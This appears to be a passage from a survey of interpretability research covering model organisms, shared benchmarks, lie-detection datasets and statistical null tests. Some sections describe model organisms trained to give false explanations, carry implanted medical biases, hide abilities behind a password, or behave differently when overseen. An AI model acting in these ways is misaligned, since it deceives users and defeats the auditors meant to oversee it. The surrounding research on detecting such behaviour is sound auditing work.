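A tool's success can also mislead if the investigator could have learned the same thing by prompting the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and presents a benchmark built to remove it.

Each of Pando's 720 models, all based on Gemma 2 2B, makes a yes-or-no decision from ten facts. One group decides whether to buy a car, given facts such as its brand, price and condition. The hidden rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. A simple rule would be to buy the car only if it is second-hand.

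A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third learned to give a false explanation based on facts that play no part in the rule, and the rest did not learn to give any explanation. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, then predicted 90 more. The table gives the percentage it got right.

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful | False |
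|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanations of itself were truthful, asking for them was the best method. Otherwise, gradients for each part of the input helped a little, and relevance patching, a refined version of the same idea, helped slightly more. The other white-box tools added almost nothing.

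Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let I be the information that its output carries about the model's next decision, beyond what the agent already knows from the examples and the explanation. Then

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

with I measured in nats, a unit of information. If I is 0.02, the best possible agent gains at most 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the explanation already gives away the rule, I is zero and no tool can help.

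The weaker tools mostly detected which facts were present in the text, regardless of whether the rule used them. For instance, a feature for the BMW brand was active whenever the text described a BMW, even if the rule didn't involve the brand. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in scores from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder.

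Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the method with the same tools, but the best of its 78 attempts beat relevance patching by only one or two points.

### Three criteria for a model organism

Poor results on model organisms could reflect flaws in the tools or in the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the models. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured how often the model showed its target behaviour, but none had fully reported whether it could still hold a normal conversation.

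They propose three criteria:

- **The behaviour is there.** The model shows it when the trigger is present and not when the trigger is absent.
- **The model is still capable.** It does about as well as the original on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality. A model for a special field, such as medicine, should also keep its knowledge of that field.
- **The output is natural.** This covers both the model's written reasoning and its activations.

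Wang and colleagues score the reasoning by having both models solve the same mathematics problems. A judge model is given some labelled examples and then predicts which model wrote each new solution. If it is right a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), capped at 1. The score is therefore 1 if the judge does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. To score the activations, they use the activation difference lens and measure the share of decoded words unrelated to the quirk.

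Wang and colleagues applied these measures to 80 of Pando's car-buying models, which Zhong and colleagues had trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to answer with a single "yes" or "no". On average, these models kept 85.7% of the original model's chat quality and scored 0.467 for natural reasoning, so the judge could recognise them about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues then retrained models on the same 80 rules with DPO, which reversed much of the decline.

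The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose MMLU and MT-Bench scores improved most, so part of Pando's negative result for the logit lens may come from damage to the models. But this was a correlation, and Wang and colleagues found no equally clear link for the other tools they ran.

They also re-examined 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models. Models trained on transcripts mixed with chat data had lost chat quality and wrote less natural reasoning. Those trained on documents had visible traces in their activations, and about a quarter of the decoded words were related to the cake quirk. The logit lens again did better on models that had kept more of their original ability. Its success correlated with MMLU scores at 0.76 and with MT-Bench scores at 0.61.

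### Moving the weights part of the way back

Wang and colleagues suggest repairing a damaged model by merging it with the original. For every weight in the network, they take

W = (1 − q)W_base + qW_tuned

where W_base is the original weight, W_tuned is the weight after fine-tuning, and q is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose fine-tuning raised one weight from 0.50 to 0.70. With q = 0.8, the merged weight is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66, so the model keeps 80% of the change. Setting q to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. No further training is needed.

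They tried this on new models based on Llama 3.1 8B, each with a bias in how it answers medical questions. One kind tends towards a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another recommends aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third recommends low doses for Asian patients.

The fine-tuned version of one model with the age bias chose the biased answer on 72% of relevant questions. The rate was about the same at q = 0.8 and became too low to be useful only at q = 0.6 and below. As q fell, the model's general medical accuracy rose from 82% to as much as 97% of the original model's, and its reasoning became indistinguishable from the original's.

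One plausible reason is that a model gives whichever answer scores highest, so the bias can remain when only part of the fine-tuning change is kept. Suppose the biased answer starts 2 points behind the correct one and fine-tuning puts it 3 points ahead, a change of 5. If the scores move in proportion to the weights, keeping 80% of the change leaves the biased answer 2 points ahead, and the model still gives it. At 40% the two answers tie. Damage to other abilities has no such threshold, so it can start to shrink as soon as the change is reduced.

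Merging gave the best combined scores for all three biases. DPO also did less damage than SFT, especially to medical accuracy. But plain DPO often failed to implant the age and race biases, so Wang and colleagues had to add a term to the training objective that directly raised the probability of the preferred answer.

### Whether unrelated data helps

Four groups have now tried mixing unrelated data into the training of model organisms, with different results.

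| | What the models learned | Data mixed in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | False facts, from documents | Web text, from a tenth as much to twice as much | Much weaker traces, sometimes with weaker beliefs |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Three quirks, matched for strength | Web text or chat data, equal amount | Oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two, about the same in four |
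| Zhong and colleagues | Decision rules | Web text or chat data, a quarter as much | No significant help to white-box tools |
| Wang and colleagues | Medical biases | Chat data, equal amount | Less natural reasoning in all six comparisons |

Matching for strength probably explains part of the disagreement between the first two groups. Minder and colleagues held the number of quirk documents constant, so the added text could dilute the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues kept training until the quirk was equally strong, which could undo the dilution. For the OLMo cake models trained with DPO, the mixed version took 13,504 examples, about half of them on the quirk, while the unmixed version took only 2,688. The mixed version was therefore trained on about two and a half times as many quirk examples. With documents the difference went the other way, with about 720 quirk examples for the mixed version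 and 960 for the unmixed one, so whether mixing raises or lowers the amount of quirk training depends on the recipe.

The size of the training set may also matter. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents on one subject, far more than the few hundred to few thousand examples in most of the Lottery's fine-tuning runs. A model that sees so much text on one subject has more opportunity to overfit, so it has more to gain from other text. The source dataset for the Lottery's chat data also contained about 36% duplicates, which the researchers discovered only afterwards.

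Zhong and colleagues instead hoped that mixing would preserve the model's original features and so make sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing work better. It didn't, although the logit lens scored about four points above the no-tool baseline after mixing with web text. This test had only 60 models per condition and left out the most complex rules.

Wang and colleagues object to adding chat data because of its effect on the model's writing. Their chat data was heavily formatted, and models trained with it wrote 11.1% of their reasoning as bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Their unmixed models already scored at least 0.989 for natural activations, so there was almost no trace for mixing to remove. They advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. Researchers can follow both this advice and Minder and colleagues' recommendation by first checking for a trace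 and adding other text only if they find one.

### Whether natural models are harder to read

Szablewski and colleagues' most realistic recipe, integrated DPO, produced some of the least readable models, but Wang and colleagues often found that models closer to the original were easier to read.

The two groups mean different things by a realistic model. Szablewski and colleagues want the training to resemble the way a quirk might arise in practice. Wang and colleagues judge the finished model by how much of its ability and style has survived. A training recipe can meet both standards, which may then have opposite effects on a tool. Removing the trace of a narrow subject makes the tool's task harder by taking away an easy clue, while avoiding damage makes it easier by keeping the activations in a form that the tool can decode.

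Results also differ by tool. Models trained with integrated DPO were hard to read mainly with activation oracles and steering, though the logit lens was an exception on the Italian food quirk. Wang and colleagues' clearest correlations on the earlier models also involve the logit lens. It relies on the model's own output matrix, so it may be affected more when fine-tuning disturbs the later layers.

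Even on Wang and colleagues' own medical models, the pattern depended on the bias. They counted the bias-related words that the Jacobian lens decoded from each model. For the race bias, the lens decoded more of these words from models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). On one question, the words decoded from the more accurate of two biased models included "minimal" beside the mention of an Asian patient, which hinted at the low dose. The words from the less accurate model showed only that it had registered the patient's race. For the gender bias, the lens decoded fewer bias-related words from models with better chat quality (correlation −0.40).

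These results don't yet support a general rule. Wang and colleagues didn't vary a model's abilities while holding everything else fixed, so they can't tell whether lost ability causes the poor readings or some feature of the training causes both. Researchers could test this by merging one model at several values of q that leave the quirk equally strong, then running the same tools on each version.

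### The case for continuing

Model organisms remain the main way to find out whether a tool has missed something, because nobody has a list of the hidden faults in an ordinary model.

Zhong and colleagues defend simple test models much as Gupta and colleagues defended their tiny circuits, arguing that a tool that fails on an easy case is unlikely to work in a real audit. Wang and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that these cases are always easier, since the logit lens may work less well on a damaged model than on a healthy one. Success on a model with a strong trace is also limited evidence, because the tool may have detected only the trace.

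How realistic a model organism needs to be also depends on its purpose. A comment on *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case models, which should be at least as difficult as any real case, from models that should behave like real cases. A worst-case model can be unnatural as long as it is difficult enough. The Lottery's students of DPO-trained teachers may be useful as worst-case models, since they are hard to read and take little compute to make. A researcher who wants to know how a fault develops during ordinary training needs a more realistic model.

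Narrow training is sometimes realistic. Cloud and Slocum point out that companies let customers fine-tune models on their own narrow data, so the same traces could appear in products. They also suggest that a future model with a hidden aim might be preoccupied with it even in unrelated situations, as narrowly trained models are.

Sometimes researchers can estimate how far narrow training distorts a result. One commenter on Cloud and Slocum's post had worked on a study of models that hide an ability until someone enters a password. The study measured how many training examples it took to recover the ability. After comparing fine-tuning with training from scratch on a toy task, the commenter guessed that the real number would be two to ten times higher.

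### What to measure and report

Szablewski and colleagues propose that every paper report how often its models show the quirk, and match the models it compares. They also recommend testing each tool on several recipes and base models, including students. A tool's average over many versions of a quirk is more informative than its score on one, especially if the versions differ as much as those in the Lottery did. Papers should also state whether the tool had access to the original model. In the Lottery, tools generally did better when they could compare the altered model with the original, but an auditor of a real system may have no suitable original.

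Pando also calls for a fair black-box comparison, in which the agent sees the same examples and can ask the same number of questions with and without the tool. Wang and colleagues would add their measures of capability and naturalness. Arcadia Alignment suggests checking instruction-following, needless refusals and the consistency of the model's preferences.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026), which studies models that behave differently depending on oversight, applied Arcadia Alignment's tests after every stage of training. Training on documents and then on examples made the models' preferences less consistent, and reinforcement learning reduced consistency only a little further. Overall, consistency fell much less than in earlier model organisms, and the models' general abilities stayed almost intact.

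Arcadia Alignment and Wang and colleagues both warn against training models just to pass such tests. A model could match the original on every published measure and still have a mark that none of them detects. Minder and colleagues found such a mark by looking at the first five tokens of unrelated text, and no standard check before then would have found it.

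## Shared datasets, benchmarks and open training records

To compare two interpretability methods fairly, researchers have to test both on the same inputs and score them the same way. Shared datasets supply the inputs, and benchmarks add a set of models, a scoring rule and sometimes a public ranking.

### Pairs of prompts with an expected effect

An ordinary test set contains inputs and their correct answers. An interpretability dataset also needs a second version of each input, changed in one respect, and a prediction of what the model should do when a researcher copies activations from its run on one version into its run on the other.

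The indirect-object task is one of the most studied examples. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it to study GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The prompts come from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The paper describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that seems to work roughly this way.

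A researcher can make a matched prompt by changing who gives the drink: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer is now "John". Suppose the model gives these logits, and the researcher then reruns the original prompt with one head's output copied from the matched run:

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 15 | 11 | +4 |
| Matched prompt | 11 | 15 | −4 |
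| Original prompt with the copied output | 13.5 | 12.5 | +1 |

The patching score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the copied output closes:

(original − patched) / (original − matched) = (4 − 1) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.375

A score of 0 means the head made no difference to the choice of name, and a score of 1 means copying it switched the answer completely.

As with the two capitals, the choice of matched prompt determines which components the test detects. A head that signals only that some name has appeared twice would score 0 here, because both prompts repeat a name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which removes that signal because no name repeats. *MIB*, the circuit-finding benchmark mentioned earlier, keeps scores comparable by assigning each prompt fixed matched prompts that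 everyone has to use.

Even a model's basic accuracy on the task depends on the scoring. Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *MIB* reports 92% for the same model because it counts an answer as correct only if the model ranks the right name above every other word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on its own set of prompts. A paper that says only that GPT-2 "can do" the task therefore omits information another group needs to reproduce the result.

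Writing good prompt pairs takes work because the two prompts have to line up token by token. *MIB* therefore uses only names that are a single token in every model it tests. According to *CircuitKIT* (2026), circuit research has stayed with a few standard tasks mainly because such pairs are hard to make from ordinary data.

Some datasets also include the predicted effect of changing one step in a calculation. *MIB* includes the sum 17 + 25, where adding 7 and 5 means carrying a 1. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. If a model has an internal "carry" variable, and a researcher copies only that variable from the second sum into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Any other answer is evidence against the claim that the researcher has found the variable.

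### Circuits and variables in MIB

The first of *MIB*'s two tracks scores methods for finding circuits on four tasks: the indirect-object task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, plus a small model with a known circuit.

For the ordinary models, nobody knows the true circuit, so *MIB* measures how much of the model's behaviour survives when everything outside the proposed circuit takes its activations from the matched prompt. This is the circuit's faithfulness:

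f = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" means that every component has been replaced. If the full model scores +4 and the empty circuit scores −4, a circuit that scores +3 has a faithfulness of 7/8, or 0.875, and one that scores +5 has a faithfulness of 9/8, or 1.125. A circuit can score higher than the full model if it leaves out components that lower the score. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 that do this.

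Researchers can reasonably disagree about which of these circuits is better, so *MIB* has two metrics. CPR gives higher scores for higher faithfulness, so the second circuit scores better. CMD measures how far faithfulness is from 1, and both circuits are 0.125 away, so they score equally. Both metrics combine results from circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the model's connections, so that a method can't gain an advantage by choosing a convenient size.

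In the original tests, a version of edge attribution patching called EAP-IG-inputs did best overall. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported results for eight more circuit-finding methods from three teams. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a method that averages the scores of four others raised the CPR from 1.85 to 2.43. The table below gives some of the CMD scores, where 0 is best.

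| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Plain EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Filtering out inconsistent connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | not tested |

The two new methods at the bottom of the table narrowly beat the older ones on GPT-2. But one of them did much worse than plain EAP on multiple-choice questions, and the other was not far from random on Qwen. GPT-2's indirect-object circuit is now too easy to separate good methods, and outperforming other methods on it predicts little about results on other models.

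Small score differences are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the metric can rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits produced by four common methods. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, a standard faithfulness score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. The paper attributes this to the replacement step, which puts the remaining components under conditions that wouldn't normally occur.

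*MIB*'s second track scores methods for finding variables, such as the carry in the example above. The best of the original methods was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations by training on swaps with known answers. One test is to find the variable that records the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. In Gemma 2 2B, swapping the directions that DAS found gave the predicted answer 77% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 51% for selected features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). DAS has an advantage here because it can build new directions to suit the variable, while the other two methods have to choose from a fixed set of neurons or features.

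No method did well on the carry variable. Results were at chance in Gemma, and the best method reached only 65% in Llama. The methods may have failed, or the models may add numbers without carrying and so have no carry variable to find. In the 2025 shared task, one team improved on this track's earlier results with methods that can find curved patterns as well as straight directions.

Both tracks test whether a method has found the right parts of a model, but not whether anyone can explain what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for these explanations, based on InterpBench's small models with known circuits.

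### Changing one fact about Paris

A model's activation for "Paris" can hold the city's country, continent and language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of the activation that holds just one of these facts. Its dataset covers 3,552 cities and at least 500 examples each of Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

Suppose a method claims to have found the feature for a city's continent. The test takes the value of this feature from the prompt "Tokyo is a large city" and copies it into two other runs:

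1. In "Paris is in the continent of", the answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
2. In "People in Paris speak", the answer should still be "French".

The Cause score is the share of prompts of the first kind whose answers change as they should, and the Isolation score is the share of prompts of the second kind whose answers stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. Copying the whole activation would turn Paris into Tokyo in every respect, so it could score up to 100% for Cause but close to 0% for Isolation, an average of about 50%. A method therefore has to score well above 50% to show that it has separated anything.

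Huang and colleagues got their best results on Llama 2 7B with a version of DAS that trains on both goals at once. *MIB* later reused the cities from their dataset. For the continent feature in Gemma 2 2B, DAS averaged 75%, neurons 66% and SAE features 64%, while copying the whole activation scored 48%. Perfect scores may be impossible, since a model might not store a city's country and continent separately.

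### Scoring a dictionary

SAEs have their own benchmark because researchers usually want to know whether a whole dictionary is good, not just whether it contains one feature. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored them with eight tests.

| Test | What a good result means |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The model predicts text almost as well with the SAE's output in place of its own activation |
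| Automated interpretation | A language model can describe a feature and then predict which new texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | One or a few features are enough to recognise a concept, such as a profession |
| Absorption | Features have no odd gaps, as when "starts with S" ignores 5% of words that start with S |
| RAVEL | Features separate facts about the same thing |
| Unlearning | Suppressing features removes knowledge of one subject and leaves the rest |
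| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing the features for one class damages only the classifier for that class |

A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which has to work without the larger ones. This design did best on five of the eight tests, but researchers who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it because it reconstructed activations slightly less well than other designs.

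In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each benchmark five times on the same published SAE from Gemma Scope, changing only the random seed. Most scores barely changed. But the version of TPP that removes 50 features averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. With that much noise, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be trustworthy, which is almost as large as the average score.

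TPP and SCR had worse problems than noise. In the versions that remove 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. Chanin also used SynthSAEBench, the artificial data mentioned earlier, whose known features made it possible to build a perfect SAE. On the standard version of SCR, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 ordinary ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests. They are two of the five tests on which the Matryoshka design came first, so the case for that design now rests mainly on the other three.

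The most reliable test was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even this test did not reliably distinguish SAEs of similar design. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and on many of the tests a different variant scored best for each seed. A small improvement measured from one training run per variant may therefore be due to the seed.

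### Steering and the words in the test

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with methods that don't need a dictionary, using Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features. The detection test measures how well a method recognises texts that contain a concept. The steering test measures how well it makes the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request.

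A judge model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
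|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both skills) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering. The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which fits the earlier point that a probe can find information the model doesn't use.

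The last row is a reason for caution about the detection test, because a classifier that counts words, without using the model's activations, did almost as well as the best methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain a concept, while most of the texts without it came from the Gemma model under study. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise typical words for the concept, or even differences between the two models' writing styles. Wu and colleagues had tried to make the test harder by adding texts that use a related word in another sense, but counting words still worked.

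SAEs did poorly at detecting concepts partly because their features had bad labels. When Wu and colleagues used training examples instead of published labels to choose the feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from SAEs by matching features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering came close to LoRA's score but stayed behind prompting. They kept at most the 50 best matches for each forum, whereas *AxBench* samples features at random, so their result shows that a dictionary contains some good steering features, not that it has one for whatever concept a user needs. They also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to answers that clearly contained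 the concept.

### When a false statement is a lie

Researchers who want to detect lies from a model's activations need a dataset of lies and honest statements. The usual definition of a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, so the dataset has to include evidence of what the model believes. A wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model lied, because the model may be mistaken.

Liars' Bench is a collection of model replies labelled as honest or lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one part, in which a user asks whether a statement is true and the instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive, gave the wrong answer, and answers the same question correctly when not told to deceive. In other parts, the model denies knowing something when the user has said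 they want to cause harm, or says the opposite of what it has established about itself. The types of lie included vary by model, so a detector's scores on two models may reflect different kinds of lie.

Most of these are plain false statements. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds examples from DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 items split roughly equally among fabrication, omission and exaggeration. An omission may contain no false sentence, so a probe for false statements could miss it.

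A probe can also learn the wrong feature if lies and honest replies differ in something besides honesty. In the first part of Liars' Bench, every lie follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. Similarly, if a dataset's lies all come from conversations about weapons and its honest replies all come from conversations about cooking, a probe that detects only the topic of weapons will score very well as a lie detector.

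von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how much this matters. They told three models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset contains 8,916 replies, half from the characters and half from the ordinary assistant. To establish what the assistant believes, they asked each question five times and kept it only if the assistant's answers agreed with the facts.

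In this form the dataset has the same flaw, because a probe could get every label right just by checking whether the instructions describe a flat-earther. In a second version, both the true and the false answer therefore follow the flat-earther instructions. Many of the eight published probes tested failed, particularly on this version.

Three further tests looked for the reasons. Each one separates truth from something that usually accompanies it:

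- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model comes to find the false answer more probable than the true one.
- In the belief test, the model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- In the compliance test, the model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

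Every published probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, which von Klinski and colleagues trained partly on true answers that break an instruction, passed all of them. But they designed the probe and the tests together, so another group should check it against shortcuts the first group didn't think of.

Their labels also depend on how a lie is defined. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant normally says, even when the model is openly playing a part, because users see the same false claim either way. Someone who thinks a lie requires an intention to deceive wouldn't label these role-played statements as lies, and would want a probe to ignore them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or not.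 If they are right, even a perfect score on the current datasets wouldn't establish that a detector works.

### Models with a public history

Open weights show what a model is like at the end of its training. To study how it developed, researchers need copies saved during training, called checkpoints, as well as the training text and code. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pythia models with all of these in 2023. Trott used the checkpoints to find when the attention heads described in the first section emerged.

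The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since released the larger and more modern OLMo models with the same kind of record. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 added Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their checkpoints, code, training logs and test results. The five models share a design and training recipe, which makes it easier to tell whether a difference between them comes from size. The models are hybrids, which generally means some layers use a mechanism other than attention, so findings about Pythia's attention heads may not transfer directly.

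With such a record, a group that has found an important head for the indirect-object task could investigate where it came from:

1. Run the task on every checkpoint and note when the model starts to prefer the right name.
2. Compute the head's patching score at each checkpoint. If the model could already do the task well before this score rose, something else must have done the work at first.
3. Search the training text for sentences with a similar pattern of repeated names.
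4. Restart training from a checkpoint before the head appeared, with those sentences removed. Restart it again with the original text as a comparison.

The first two steps can show only that the head and the ability appeared together. The fourth can show whether the sentences helped produce the head, if the group repeats both runs with several seeds to measure chance variation. The integrated DPO models in the Model Organism Lottery came from a similar rerun of part of OLMo 2's training.

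Retraining even a small model takes far more compute than running it. Checkpoints can miss a change that happens quickly between two saves, and researchers who resume training from a late checkpoint can't change what the model learned earlier.

### Memorised answers and missing data

A public benchmark becomes less useful as people and models learn its answers. For example, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the published circuit for indirect-object identification in detail, including the names of its head types. (GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic, but it came from Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.) If an AI agent gives this explanation after an investigation, nobody can tell whether it analysed the model or remembered the paper. InterpBench's circuits are less famous but also public, so later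 models may learn them too.

*MIB* keeps one test set private, with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This set exposes methods tuned to particular names, but not methods that researchers have tuned to the task itself, because the private prompts use the same kind of question. *MIB* warns about this risk and includes the two multiple-choice tasks because few interpretability researchers had studied them.

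Open training data makes some of these problems easier to check. For instance, Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't tell whether the text used to train Gemma Scope included Stack Exchange posts, whose presence might explain why its features match the forums' tags. With an SAE trained on public text, they could have searched for the posts.

Public data doesn't always stay public. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which included the text of nearly 200,000 pirated books. In 2023 a site that hosted the Pile removed it after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Researchers can still use Pythia's checkpoints, but if they retrain a model without the books to test some other change, they change the training data as well. Licences can also limit reuse. A group that finds wrong labels in a dataset can't publish a corrected version if the licence forbids sharing altered copies.

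Benchmarks can also depend on a closed model. Wu and colleagues generated *AxBench*'s data with the 18 July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. Other groups can reuse the 500 published concepts, but once OpenAI retires that version, nobody will be able to add new ones in exactly the same way.

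## When a repeatable analysis is still wrong

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, so a few passed by chance. Anyone who reran the analysis on the same scans would have got the same result.

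*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Its main demonstration uses a copy of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found patterns in the activations that correlated with whether a review was positive or negative. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

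Correcting for the number of tests should remove the individual patterns, as it would have for the salmon, but not the probe's success, because the information is in the activations. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a review that contains "awful" has a different average activation from one that contains "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. Concluding that the network had computed the sentiment would be a mistake.

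Methods other than probes also have this problem. The paper cites work in which sparse autoencoders found apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and other work in which methods for matching a network to an algorithm succeeded on random networks.

### Testing an explanation against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. They would first state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure a wrong answer. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error over the questions q:

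L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures the difference between two answers. For a circuit, a typical question is what the model outputs when a researcher disables everything outside the circuit, and the allowed explanations are subsets of the model's connections. Like a pollster, the researcher should report a margin of error.

The researcher should also test the result against a null hypothesis, a dull alternative that could have produced it. Here the null hypothesis is that the trained network is no different, for this purpose, from a random one. Suppose a probe scores 78% on the trained network. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on B networks with the same design and random weights, and counts the number k that score at least as high. The p-value is

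p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 99 random networks reach 78%, then p = (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04. If the trained network were another random one, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would be in the top four 4% of the time. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the researcher would reject the null hypothesis.

The number of random networks limits how small p can be. With 20 networks the minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, and with 99 it is 0.01. This limit matters when a researcher tests many layers. If the 12 layers of BERT were all no better than random and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass at 0.05 about 46% of the time. Dividing the threshold by 12 corrects for this, but p then has to be at most about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

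The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each.

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer clearly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers better |
| Map coordinates of places | Pythia-160M | Final layers better |

In the sentiment test, every layer of the trained model had beaten guessing by a wide margin, so the choice of comparison reversed the conclusion. In the map coordinates test, the random networks kept Pythia's trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Trained layers raised this only slightly, while random layers lowered it to about 38%.

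BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, but these results show that this probe can't separate that from what the words alone predict. Other null hypotheses test other things. Shuffling the labels, for instance, tests whether the probe can fit noise, and randomising one block tests what that block adds. A group could get an impressive p-value by picking an easy comparison, so it has to report which one it used. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar, and exempts exploratory work meant only to suggest hypotheses.

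### How circuits change with the analysis

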